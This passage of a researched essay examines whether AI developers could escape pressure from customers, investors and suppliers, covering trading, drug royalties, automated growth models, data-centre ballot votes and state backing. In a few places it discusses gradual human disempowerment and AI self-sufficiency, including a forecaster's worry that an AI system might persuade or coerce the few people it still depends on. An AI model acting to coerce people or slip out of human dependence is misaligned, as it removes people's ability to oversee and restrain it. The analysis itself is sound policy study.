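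Products are also the only route with a large enough existing market. The research firm Gartner forecast that the world would spend more than $1.2 trillion on software in 2025. A developer would need about 7% of that to take in $80 billion, though it would have to spend part of this revenue on making and selling the products.

Altman publicly rejected the idea the same week. He said he wanted to put AI in everyone's hands and called concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing". OpenAI made the same commitment in *Built for broad benefit*, and in August Altman again warned against leaving AI to a handful of companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). These statements of intention do not bind OpenAI if its finances change.

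Commercial reasons to keep selling are probably a stronger safeguard. A developer that withheld its models would lose most of its income from selling access, which Big Technology described as a serious problem for companies about to list their shares. The policy writer Ball writes in *35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do* that a developer recovers much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up. Each week of delay shortens that period. When the US government was considering controls that would delay releases, the investor Paul Kedrosky told Axios that investors might lower their valuations of the developers (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

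Customers also supply records of real use. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* argues that these are one of the best ways to improve a model and a major reason subscriptions are so generous. By an estimate it cites, a $200 plan could buy $8,000 worth of Claude at the prices businesses pay, or $14,000 worth of OpenAI's coding agent. A developer that kept its best model private would lose the chance to learn from millions of people using it.

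A developer can avoid most of these costs with a shorter delay, using a new model internally for a few months and releasing it when the next one is ready. *Model access for third parties*, another forum post, predicts that public models will lag the best internal ones by three to six months. That would give developers a head start on their own products and research while still letting them collect most of the revenue from selling access.

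### Which models have developers held back, and why?

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview when it announced the model on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in important software. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never published a model card, the document describing a model's abilities and risks, without putting the model on general sale. A week later OpenAI announced its own hacking model, also for vetted users only.

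Anthropic's stated reason was safety. The model was very good at breaking into software, and Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that nobody had yet developed safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. It said it wanted to make the same abilities generally available once such safeguards existed.

Restricting a model can also be good business. The Economist gave three reasons in *Release tension* (2026):

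- Rivals cannot distill a model that they cannot use.
- Anthropic was short of computing power, and Mythos seemed to need a lot of it, so a small group of users was easier to serve.
- Makers of tools such as Cursor cannot build on a model they have no access to, so customers who want it may have to use the developer's own tools.

The two explanations predict different behaviour. A developer worried about misuse would withhold only the dangerous abilities, let trustworthy defenders use them even if they are competitors, and relax the limits when safeguards improve. A developer protecting its profits would keep rivals out and also withhold the model's ordinary abilities.

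On this test, Anthropic seems to have restricted Mythos Preview mainly for safety. Its rivals Google and Microsoft were among the first to get the model, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that on 9 June the company put a model of the same class, Fable 5, on general sale with safeguards that block risky requests. The latest versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model. The only abilities Anthropic now reserves for vetted organisations are those in cybersecurity and biology that Fable's safeguards limit, so it is not withholding its best general-purpose AI from paying customers.

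At launch, Anthropic secretly weakened Fable 5's answers to people trying to build advanced language models. It said this was to avoid speeding up developers with poorer safeguards, and estimated that the change would affect about 0.03% of traffic. But those developers were also its competitors, so the restriction suited its business well. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a critical commentary, compares the policy to Google barring people from using its search engine to research a rival one. After a backlash, Anthropic kept the restriction but began telling users when it passed such requests to a weaker model. According to Stratechery, Anthropic sincerely believes its safety arguments and also profits from them, which makes it hard for outsiders to separate the motives.

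OpenAI's treatment of Cursor was more plainly commercial. On 12 November, OpenAI cut off Cursor's access to its models after SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, bought Cursor. *The great segmentation*, a post on an investor's blog, reports that OpenAI cited earlier breaches of contract. Here the supplier used the threat of exit against its customer.

### Could it live by trading?

A developer has more reason to keep a model secret if it predicts prices than if it writes code, because price forecasts lose their value once other traders have them. The developer would need no subscribers, since its profits would come from the investors on the other side of its trades, who would have done better by not trading with it.

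High-Flyer's support for DeepSeek is a small precedent, although people ran the fund. OpenAI's spending would be much harder to cover. *The Man Who Solved the Market*, Gregory Zuckerman's history of Renaissance Technologies, puts the trading profits of the firm's Medallion fund, probably the most successful ever, at about $105 billion between 1988 and 2018. OpenAI would spend that in 16 months at $80 billion a year. Jane Street, a much larger trading firm, took in $20.5 billion in 2024 and passed that total in the first nine months of 2025.

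Big trades also eat into their own profit, since buying a cheap share pushes its price up. Traders find that this cost grows roughly with the square root of the amount they trade. If Q is the size of a purchase in hundreds of millions of dollars, e is how underpriced the share is and k is the average cost of buying the first $100 million, then

profit = Q × (e − k√Q)

Suppose a share is 2% too cheap, and buying $100 million of it raises the average price the trader pays by 0.5%. If that increase grows with the square root of the amount bought, a $100 million purchase earns $1.5 million and a $400 million purchase earns $4 million. Profit peaks at about $4.7 million, on a purchase of roughly $710 million, and falls to zero at $1.6 billion. Medallion's managers limited the fund to about $10 billion for a similar reason, since larger trades move prices further against the buyer.

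Greater skill raises the limit quickly. If the AI could find a share that was 4% too cheap, the highest possible profit would be eight times as large, about $38 million. A much better forecaster could therefore earn more than past traders have. But pricing errors that large are rare, and a rival with a similar model would find the same ones. Traders who kept losing to an unusually well-informed buyer would also start charging more to trade.

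The developer would also need capital. To make $80 billion a year at a 20% return, it would have to put $400 billion at risk, far more than the $248.6 billion that Anthropic had after its November share sale. Anthropic also needs that money for its compute commitments. Trading might supply a useful part of a developer's income, but no leading AI developer is known to support itself that way.

### Could it live on inventions?

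A developer whose AI invented a valuable drug or material could earn money from that one discovery for years. Patients, insurers and health services would pay for a drug, and manufacturers for a material. A patent would protect the developer from the competition that pushes down the price of ordinary AI work, until the patent expired or a rival's AI invented something better.

AI has become good at some early steps of drug development. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a 24-hour test of designing new proteins that attach to a chosen target, up from 79.1% for the previous version. Many medicines work by attaching to a target, but a protein that does so in a laboratory may still be useless or harmful in a patient.

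Testing is the slow part of drug development. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group, studied drugs in development from 2011 to 2020 and found that only 7.9% of those entering human trials won approval, after an average of 10.5 years. Better designs should raise the success rate, but doctors still have to wait to see how a drug affects people. OpenAI needs investors now, so drug income that arrives in the late 2030s would not free it from them.

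AI-invented drugs could eventually bring in large sums. Merck's cancer drug Keytruda brought in $29.5 billion in 2024, so three drugs that size would match OpenAI's yearly spending. But an AI developer would probably license its discoveries to drug companies, which have the factories and know how to run trials. If it received a tenth of sales, it would need 27 drugs that size to match the same spending. No leading developer has yet reported income from such drugs close to this scale.

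Software reaches buyers much faster, as Claude Code did. It also has the weakest protection from competitors, because an AI that can write a program cheaply can usually write a competing one. Inventions therefore either make money quickly but soon lose sales to rivals, or are well protected but take a decade to make money.

### Could it save enough by replacing staff?

Replacing employees with AI would reduce the amount a developer has to earn, but only slightly, because computing is by far the biggest cost. Suppose a developer with OpenAI's $80 billion of spending has 10,000 employees who each cost $500,000 a year in cash. Eliminating their pay would save $5 billion, or about 6%. This excludes pay in shares, which uses no cash.

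AI workers aren't free either. In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at customer prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users used $23,000 a day, or $5.75 million a year. These researchers were using AI alongside their own work, so the figures don't show what replacing them would cost. But if each job took $600,000 of AI, and OpenAI's own cost was half what customers pay, replacing all 10,000 people would take $3 billion of computing and so save only $2 billion.

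Replacing employees with AI would mainly change who has influence over the developer. Employees can quit or protest, as OpenAI's did over the Pentagon contract. A developer that replaced them would no longer face that pressure and would depend more on its suppliers of computing, but it would need its customers and investors almost as much as before.

### Buyers who don't know whom they are paying

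A developer that matched Jane Street's $20 billion from trading, collected $3 billion in royalties on one drug as successful as Keytruda and saved $2 billion on staff would cover $25 billion of the $80 billion. Products and services would have to bring in the other $55 billion. Some of the people buying them would know they were paying the developer, as users of Claude Code do today.

Most of the ways a developer's AI could earn money would replace its existing customers with people who don't know they are dealing with the developer, and so cannot boycott it. A pension fund that sells shares on an exchange cannot tell who bought them. A patient has no easy way to find out that an AI developer collects a royalty on a medicine, and would be unlikely to stop taking the medicine in protest. Even software can reach its users under another company's brand.

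In the inequality p × L × w > B, the money at stake (L) can be as large as it is now, since it all still comes from outside. But the chance that people leave because of the developer's conduct (p) falls almost to zero. The developer would need money as much as ever, and could value every dollar highly, without worrying much about what the people paying thought of it.

The companies that the developer works through would still know it was involved. Trading requires brokers and exchanges, selling a new drug requires a manufacturer, and selling software under another company's name requires that company's cooperation. There are few such companies, and some would be hard to replace, so by Pfeffer and Salancik's tests they could have more power over the developer than millions of subscribers do now. But they would also be making money from the arrangement. A broker might drop a client that broke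 the law or looked unable to pay its debts, but would have little reason to drop one for skipping a safety test.

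## Could an AI economy run without human buyers or outside suppliers?

A developer that lived on trading profits, drug royalties or software sales would still get its money from people, whether or not they knew it. If AI replaced most paid work, those people would have less to spend. A common objection is therefore that AI companies will always need ordinary customers, because those customers' wages pay for most of what the economy sells.

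*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes a version of this argument from the writer Martin Ford, who says that the people who rely on jobs for their income also buy the products, so an economy built on mass markets must decline once automation has taken most of the jobs. The union leader Walter Reuther made the same point when he said that robots do not buy cars. In 2026 a column published by the office of Senator Sanders, *Who’s Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, applied the argument to AI companies, warning that they are worth little if people lack the income to pay for AI. The column cited a prediction by the investor Carson Block that AI could eliminate 15% of knowledge workers' jobs within three years.

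### Can companies replace shoppers?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts American consumer spending at around 70% of GDP and pay for labour at around 60%. If wages fell by a tenth and households cut their spending by the same dollar amount, demand would drop by 6% of GDP. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, that is $1.8 trillion a year, or about ten times what Alphabet planned to invest in 2026.

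But employers who stop paying those wages keep the money as profit or pass it on through lower prices. The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say argued in the early 1800s that production creates enough income to buy whatever it produces. Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, asks whether mass job losses would break that rule. The income supports demand only if somebody spends it. Sales fall if the owners leave their extra profit idle, but they can hold up without the workers' spending if the owners buy yachts or build new factories.

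Suppose an economy produces $100 of goods a year after replacing worn-out equipment. People buy $80 of them, and companies buy the other $20 to expand. For example, a mine buys robots, a robot maker buys steel and computing power, and a power company buys solar panels. Suppose every $2 of investment adds $1 to yearly output, and people keep buying $80 of goods a year.

| Year | Output | Bought by people | Bought by companies to expand | People's share |
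|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $80 | $20 | 80% |
| 1 | $110 | $80 | $30 | 73% |
| 2 | $125 | $80 | $45 | 64% |
| 3 | $148 | $80 | $68 | 54% |
| 4 | $181 | $80 | $101 | 44% |
| 5 | $232 | $80 | $152 | 35% |

Output more than doubles although people buy nothing extra. The economy could grow even if people became poorer. If they cut their spending to $60 in year 0 and companies bought $40 of goods instead of $20, output the next year would be $120 instead of $110. If companies did not buy the extra $20 of goods, those goods would go unsold, and companies would cut production and jobs, much as Ford feared.

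AI companies already buy a lot from one another. Anthropic, for example, rents computing from its rivals SpaceX and Google. *When AIs become consumers* describes how this could lead to technology companies selling energy, memory, network access and processing to AI systems instead of food and clothes to people. But AI companies still need money from outside the group. Anthropic pays SpaceX with money from its investors and from customers, many of which are businesses that sell to the public.

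History offers some support for the sceptics. *Beyond AI Taking Jobs*, which argues that human consumption is not essential, concedes that investment and government spending drove remarkable growth in the United States, the Soviet Union and China, but only for a time. One reason such booms end is that a country runs out of workers for its new factories. Automation would remove that limit, but a boom could still end because the factories made more than anyone wanted.

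### Von Neumann's growth model

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the extreme case in 1937. His model gives the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it puts everything it produces back into production. QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* states the condition for growth by a factor α each period as

xB ≥ αxA

A lists what each production process uses up, B lists what it makes, and x is how heavily the economy runs each process. The condition requires this period's output of every good to cover next period's larger needs. The solution is the mix of processes that allows the largest α.

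Suppose an economy makes only machines and power, and production uses up both within a year. Making one machine takes 0.1 machines and 0.4 units of power, and making one unit of power takes 0.4 machines and 0.1 units of power. With 100 of each, the economy can make 200 of each by the next year, because making that many takes exactly 100 of each. The growth factor α is therefore 2, and the economy doubles every year. If people took a quarter of the machines and power for their own use, the remaining 75 of each would make only 150 of each, so human consumption slows growth in this model.

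The model makes strong assumptions. The economy produces every good that its processes use, so it never has to buy from outside. Technology stays the same. Doubling every input doubles the output, so land and ore never run short. Workers matter only through the goods they consume. *Even if workers could live on air* (2014) points out that if wages are zero, the model can describe an economy in which robots make robots.

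Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, applied von Neumann's method to the US government's records of what 402 industries buy from one another in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He found that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its physical output about once a year, or every 20 months if it reinvested only half its output. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes, and because extra factories are useless without workers to staff them.

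The calculation shows that such growth is physically possible, but not why anyone would want it. A reader of Binder's more technical *The AI industrial explosion part 1* asked, "who is buying a car every other day?" Other readers suggested an arms race, or a ruler's wish to remake the world to fit an ideology or religion. Binder also expects competition to drive reinvestment, since if economies double every year, a country two years ahead would produce four times as much as its rival. In each case, the machines' owners want power or security and have little need for customers.

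### How long do AI companies need shoppers?

The warnings about lost demand and the models of automated growth mostly concern different periods. AI already does a lot of office work, but robots do little of the work of building factories and power stations. If office workers lost their wages in the next few years, there would not yet be a self-expanding robot industry to replace their spending. AI companies would suffer too, and OpenAI would probably suffer first because it needs outside money every year.

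*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about timing. Its model compares an economy where AI helps produce more AI with one where it doesn't. Wages, prices and output are the same in both until the industries that make final goods have fully adopted AI. After that, using AI to make AI keeps growth going, while wage inequality keeps widening.

Even after full automation, shifting production away from consumer goods would take time, because a sofa factory cannot quickly start making robots. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, Binder held human consumption at today's level and calculated how fast the rest of the economy could grow with equipment running around the clock. In this calculation, the share of output reinvested passed 60% by the second year and approached 90% by the fourth. Binder doubts that any real economy would hold consumption fixed for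 that long.

Manual jobs might boom in the early years. Binder expects investors to compete for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods and draw more people into factories for a while. But an accountant who loses a job in one city may not be able to take a construction job in another, so such a boom would not rule out the slump that Sanders's office and Kotlikoff fear.

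*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* notes that all the forecasts of AI-driven growth it examined were positive, and that the papers behind them did not consider a collapse in demand. The forecasts are therefore not evidence against such a collapse. For now, AI companies need people with money to spend, though that money can come from benefits, dividends or savings as well as wages.

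### What happens to boycotts

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the economy without any AI system seizing power. In their view, economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these systems depend on human work. As AI takes over the work, that dependence weakens, and so do the ways people can deliberately apply pressure. A harmful industry that struggles to recruit can use AI workers, a union can no longer stop production by striking, and consumers who have lost their wages have less money to withhold.

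AI would also make more of the purchases. Companies could let it choose suppliers and investments, and individuals could rely on its recommendations. If people tell it to consider only price and quality, it won't leave a supplier over its conduct, and p in the inequality for exit (the chance that customers leave because of the conduct) will fall. But AI could also make boycotts easier. Boycotts usually weaken because people forget or lose interest, but a shopping assistant given its owner's principles could avoid a company in every purchase.

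Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, people stay well off but have a shrinking share of the economy. In the table of the growing economy, a boycott by a tenth of consumers would cut companies' sales by 8% in year 0 but only about 3.5% in year 5, even though the boycotters would give up just as much. In the absolute version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford necessities.

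*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a rough but detailed critique, objects that income from an AI economy would still go to people. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition between cheap copies could push wages down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax those wages heavily. This would concentrate wealth in a few hands, which the critique accepts as a serious risk, but it would not disempower everyone.

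This objection does little to show that boycotts would still work. Customers who have lost bargaining power to a few rich owners are no better off than customers who have lost it to machines. Owning capital today also doesn't guarantee owning the capital that matters later. English aristocrats had land, money and political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but many of them missed out on most of the new wealth.

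The critique also argues that the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and countries are unlikely to compete so fiercely that they lose control themselves, especially if honest AI advisers warn them. It estimates that all humans losing power even though AI reliably does as intended is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by AI that doesn't do as intended. That may be right, but those few dozen people are the ones customers and investors are supposed to restrain by leaving.

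Another objection is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies which profit from replacing people will spend some of that profit to influence laws and public opinion, so the public may have less power to fix the problem by the time it is obvious. This reply is plausible but hard to test, and money buys much more political influence over AI in some cases than in others, as American voters showed in November 2026.

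### What money cannot always buy

A developer with all the income it could want would still need advanced chips, electricity, land, building permits and skilled people. If a customer leaves, the developer can replace the lost money with money from somebody else. But if a supplier refuses to deliver and no other supplier exists, offering more money may not help.

In the inequality for customers leaving, p × L × w > B, the threat shrinks with w, the value the controller puts on a dollar. For a supplier's refusal, w drops out:

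q × V > B

Here q is the chance that the supplier refuses because of the company's conduct, and V is how much the controller values whatever the refusal would prevent. The earlier shortcut was worth $30 million to the controller. If w is 0.01, a 40% chance of losing $200 million in sales counts as a loss of only $0.8 million. But a 5% chance that a supplier blocks a project the controller values at $2 billion counts as a $100 million loss, which is enough to deter the shortcut.

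Chips are the clearest case of dependence on outside suppliers. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra notes that Google designs its own AI chips but still relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. DeepSeek has already met this kind of limit, and its founder complained about the American ban on exporting advanced chips.

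Money alone would not quickly produce a second TSMC, because much of what its staff know isn't written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects AI to learn these skills through training or experiment, because automating chip production would be so profitable. But an AI developer might not get the training data, because the companies that employ the experts may not want to help create a competitor.

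Suppliers have great power over AI developers but little reason to use it on the public's behalf. A chip maker wants to be paid and may never ask how a customer tests its models. A developer that owns its chips can also keep running for years after suppliers refuse to sell it more. Refusal therefore hurts a developer that wants to grow much more than one that is content with what it has. Unlike the chip maker, many residents of a town where a developer wants to build would gain nothing from the sale.

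### The November votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and opponents of the industry won 40 (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). Ohio held 21 of the votes. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects. Ruddock counts thirteen states but reports the same pattern (*Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, 2026).

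Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. Residents of Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it. Charter amendments backed by the campaign group Conserve Ohio passed in all ten other Ohio cities and villages that voted on them, several with more than 70% of the vote.

Industry groups linked to Leading the Future, the political fund that OpenAI's president supports, had put millions into elections across the country. Ruddock judges that the spending achieved little. This fits the idea that money cannot always overcome a refusal, although nobody knows how the votes would have gone without it.

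The state-level results may matter more than the local ones. Goldman Sachs estimates, according to Stanciuc, that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott told the environmental regulator in September to halt data centre permits. He then lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who wants to stop construction until the state passes new laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. It is uncertain whether a halt would apply to Texas sites already under construction, such as Nexus Hubbard, a 6,400-megawatt project meant mostly for Anthropic. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine also want a pause.

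But most of these voters were objecting to the local effects of data centers rather than to how developers use or test AI. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over electricity bills, water use and pollution, and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds concern about local control. A ban slows the growth of careful and reckless developers alike, so it doesn't reward good conduct. A town could offer permission in return for better conduct, but it would be more likely to ask for cheaper electricity than for safety tests.

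Developers can also build elsewhere. Binder expects a ban in one American state to send construction to a neighbouring state, and a ban in one country to send it abroad. Moving is easier when only a few places object. If the states in Goldman's estimate did restrict building, developers would have to find other sites for nearly half their planned American capacity, while their contracts oblige them to keep paying for computing.

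### How long would a self-sufficient industry take to build?

A developer could do entirely without outside suppliers only if AI and robots could mine the ore, make the chips, generate the power and repair the machines. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, defines full self-sufficiency as an AI population's ability to survive and grow with no humans alive, and considers it plausible within 5 to 10 years. In a conversation with Lee, Cotra thought it more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening, with a median guess of 50 years.

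Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra thinks the main limit on humanoid robots is weak AI, and that AI is improving fast. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are also a problem, because they lack the human hand's sense of touch and need frequent repair. Six years before the conversation, Lee had seen delivery robots that worked well and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company that makes them has grown a lot since then, but most places still have none.

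Other estimates cover how fast industry could grow once AI is good enough to do all the work, without predicting when that will be. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar argue that human workers directed by AI could first raise physical output about tenfold within a few years, through better productivity, better management and more people in manual jobs. Robot factories could then copy themselves about once a year. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* allows 3 to 5 years for robot makers to use up the capacity of existing supply chains before yearly doubling begins.

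| Estimate | What it measures | Starting point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | AI that could survive and grow without people | Now | Probably within 10 years |
| Lee | AI that could survive and grow without people | Now | Median of 50 years |
| *The AI industrial explosion part 2* | First doubling of energy output | Full automation of work becomes possible | About 4 years |
| *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* | Robot makers reach the limits of existing supply chains | Industry begins converting to robots | 3–5 years |
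| *The industrial explosion* | Robot factories copy themselves | Robots can replace human physical labour | About 1 year per copy |
| Binder | Physical output doubles, with everything reinvested | Industry is already fully automated | About 1 year |

The short times in the lower rows run from the point when AI can do all human mental work, so they are not forecasts for the 2030s. Binder says nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. If the first doubling takes four years, energy output would double by about 2034 in one case and 2054 in the other. The estimates are also not fully independent, since Binder thanks Davidson for comments and both assume that AI can do the mental work.

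Within that assumption, Binder's result is fairly robust. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* allows for robots costing $30,000 each, harder mining and an average six-month lag before new buildings become productive, and still finds that output doubles in 1.2 years with factories working at emergency levels. One illustration that leaves room for human consumption gives 2.2 years. The result is less secure on chips. A reader argued that chip production might be very hard to double each year, and Binder replied that chips make up a small part of the equipment needed but admitted to not having studied the problem in detail. Even as a small part of the equipment, chips could limit the growth of everything else if nobody can make them faster.

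Robot production shows that this process is still at an early stage. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. If that pace continued for five years, they would make about 16 million in 2030. But fast growth is easier to reach from a tiny base than to sustain. Production of robotic arms, a much older industry, was doubling only every eight years.

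These estimates also describe a whole economy, and to match it one developer would have to control far more than its own data centres and factories. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile where robots do 99% of the work but somebody still has to be there for the rest. Cotra guesses that AI currently depends on tens of millions of people, and worries that if that number fell to thousands or hundreds, a developer or an AI system might find enough people it could persuade or coerce.

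## Does state backing free a developer from the market?

A state can already give a developer land, permits, electricity and money, long before robots could supply any of them. If it also covers the developer's losses, the developer could keep operating even without customers. The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied such companies and said they had a soft budget constraint, meaning they expected a state or parent company to cover their losses.

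### What rescue did to state firms

Kornai set out the idea of the soft budget constraint in *Economics of Shortage* (1980), which explained why goods were so often unavailable in socialist countries. A private company that keeps spending more than it earns eventually closes, but officials kept Hungarian state firms open with subsidies, tax relief, easy loans or permission to charge higher prices. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Maskin, Kornai and Roland, 2003) extended the idea to any organisation, such as a hospital or a bank, whose losses another organisation will cover.

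Managers who expect a rescue have little reason to economise on steel or turn down a new machine, even if the rescue never comes. Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021) quotes the economist Gérard Roland, who explains that firms that expected a rescue barely responded to prices and kept demanding more supplies, which led to general shortages. The shortages took away what power customers had left, because a buyer who disliked one factory's goods could rarely find another seller. Managers did better by cultivating the officials who decided on rescues.

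Governments find it hard to stop rescuing companies even when they want to. Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed why in a 1995 model of lending. Suppose a state has put $10 billion into a data centre that needs another $5 billion to finish and will then be worth $7 billion. The project loses $8 billion overall, but once the first $10 billion is spent, finishing it leaves the state $2 billion better off than abandoning it. So the state pays, and a developer that foresees this will start projects it shouldn't.

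The inequality for exit needs one more term to include this. If s is the share of a loss that the controller expects the state to cover, losing customers deters the controller only if

p × L × (1 − s) × w > B

Even a partial rescue by the state can make customers powerless. In the earlier example of the skipped safety review, the threat weighed $80 million, more than the $30 million gain from skipping it. If the controller expects the state to cover half the loss, the threat weighs $40 million and still works. If the controller expects the state to cover three quarters, the threat weighs only $20 million and the controller skips the review.

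A rescue protects the company, but not necessarily the people running it. When the US government bailed out General Motors in 2009, it made the chief executive resign. Managers who expect to lose their jobs in a rescue still have reason to fear losing customers.

State-owned firms changed when government support weakened. Brian Pinto, Marek Belka and Stefan Krajewski followed 75 large state-owned manufacturers in Poland after the government cut subsidies and tightened credit in 1990. Many cut costs and looked for new customers while still state-owned. Elisabetta Bertero and Laura Rondi studied Italian state manufacturers from 1977 to 1993. Firms under financial pressure raised their productivity and shed staff only after the late 1980s, when the government's own debts and European rules on state aid had made rescues less likely.

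Poland also opened its markets to imports in 1990, so smaller subsidies don't explain everything that happened there. Both studies measured efficiency, so they don't show whether the firms treated outsiders any better once they needed customers again.

### Five kinds of backing

States support companies in several ways, and most of them fall well short of a promise to cover every loss.

| Form of backing | Effect on customers' threat to leave | Effect on investors' threat to leave |
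|---|---|---|
| Government purchases | Replace some lost customers, but the state can leave too | Small, because income looks safer |
| Loans and guarantees | Small, because the company still has to repay | Large, because lenders no longer bear the risk |
| Share stake | Small, unless the state keeps adding money | Moderate, because the state replaces some investors |
| Cheap energy and land | Small, because the company needs slightly less income | Small, because it needs slightly less capital |
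| Full ownership | Can remove it, if the state covers all losses | Removes it, because outsiders have no shares to sell |

A government loan guarantee mainly affects lenders. A bank with a guaranteed loan gets its money back even if the borrower fails, so it has no financial reason to ask how the borrower behaves. The effect on the developer is smaller. If a guarantee let OpenAI borrow $100 billion at 6% instead of 9%, it would save $3 billion a year, less than half of the $7 billion it would lose in 2026 if a fifth of its revenue disappeared.

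Even a state that fully owns a company does not always cover its losses. It can tell the company to live on what it earns, as the Polish government in effect did.

### The dispute over a federal backstop

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the company hoped banks, private investors and perhaps the government would help it pay for chips. She spoke of a federal "backstop", a guarantee that would make borrowing cheaper. Within hours she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking one and that the word had muddied the point.

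The White House adviser David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout the next day. He reasoned that the United States had at least five leading developers, so if one failed, others would take its place. Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies from bad decisions. He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories.

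But OpenAI had asked for other help. In a letter of 27 October, it urged the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip manufacturing to data centres, AI servers and equipment for the power grid. On $40 billion of eligible spending, the credit would be worth $14 billion. Unlike a rescue, it would subsidise construction whether or not the company was in financial trouble.

Sacks's argument gives good reason to expect no rescue if a single developer fails. It is weaker if several fail together, or if one has borrowed so much that its failure would endanger banks and suppliers. On a podcast released that same week, Altman had said the government ends up as the insurer of last resort once something is big enough, though he later said he hadn't meant a bailout of OpenAI. Expecting a rescue would give developers an incentive to grow too large to abandon, an incentive familiar to Kornai's managers.

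Lenders do not seem to be counting on a rescue. If they were, OpenAI would not find borrowing so expensive.

### How much money have states supplied?

The US government has become a shareholder in several technology companies. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, paid mostly from grants it had already awarded to Intel. The stake gives the government little control over the company, because it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters.

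A month earlier the Pentagon had made a much more protective deal with MP Materials, which mines rare earths for magnets. The Pentagon bought $400 million of the company's shares and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years, nearly twice the market price at the time, however little customers want to pay. A similar deal for AI would guarantee a developer a minimum price for its computing even if nobody wanted its models.

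Gulf states have invested directly in AI developers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and reportedly planned to contribute about $7 billion to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture. Humain, owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced a $3 billion investment in xAI in February 2026.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, weighed taking investment from the Gulf in a July 2025 memo to staff that *WIRED* obtained. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and admitted that taking it would probably enrich dictators. He also worried that investors who might join future rounds would gain some influence even without votes. But he concluded that a company could hardly operate on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. Qatar's sovereign fund joined Anthropic's next funding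 round in September.

Money from Gulf funds makes developers less dependent on other investors, which is the first of the three kinds of independence. If pension funds refused to finance a developer over its conduct, a Gulf fund could take their place. But Gulf funds expect a return and have not promised to cover anyone's losses, so their money does not create a soft budget constraint.

In China, both the central government and cities support AI developers. A national AI fund set up in January 2025 had 60 billion yuan (about $8.2 billion). In March 2025, state investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan into the developer Zhipu, equal to about 60% of its loss the year before. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips.

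Cheap electricity does little to free a developer from the market. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, power for a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $880 million a year, so halving the price saves about $440 million, or roughly 0.5% of OpenAI's yearly spending. A developer also has to run its machines to benefit, and it would have less reason to run them if it lost its customers.

The next table compares these sums with the $80 billion in cash that OpenAI expects to spend in 2026.

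| Backing | Amount | Time it would fund OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreement with one developer, at most | $200 million | Under 1 day |
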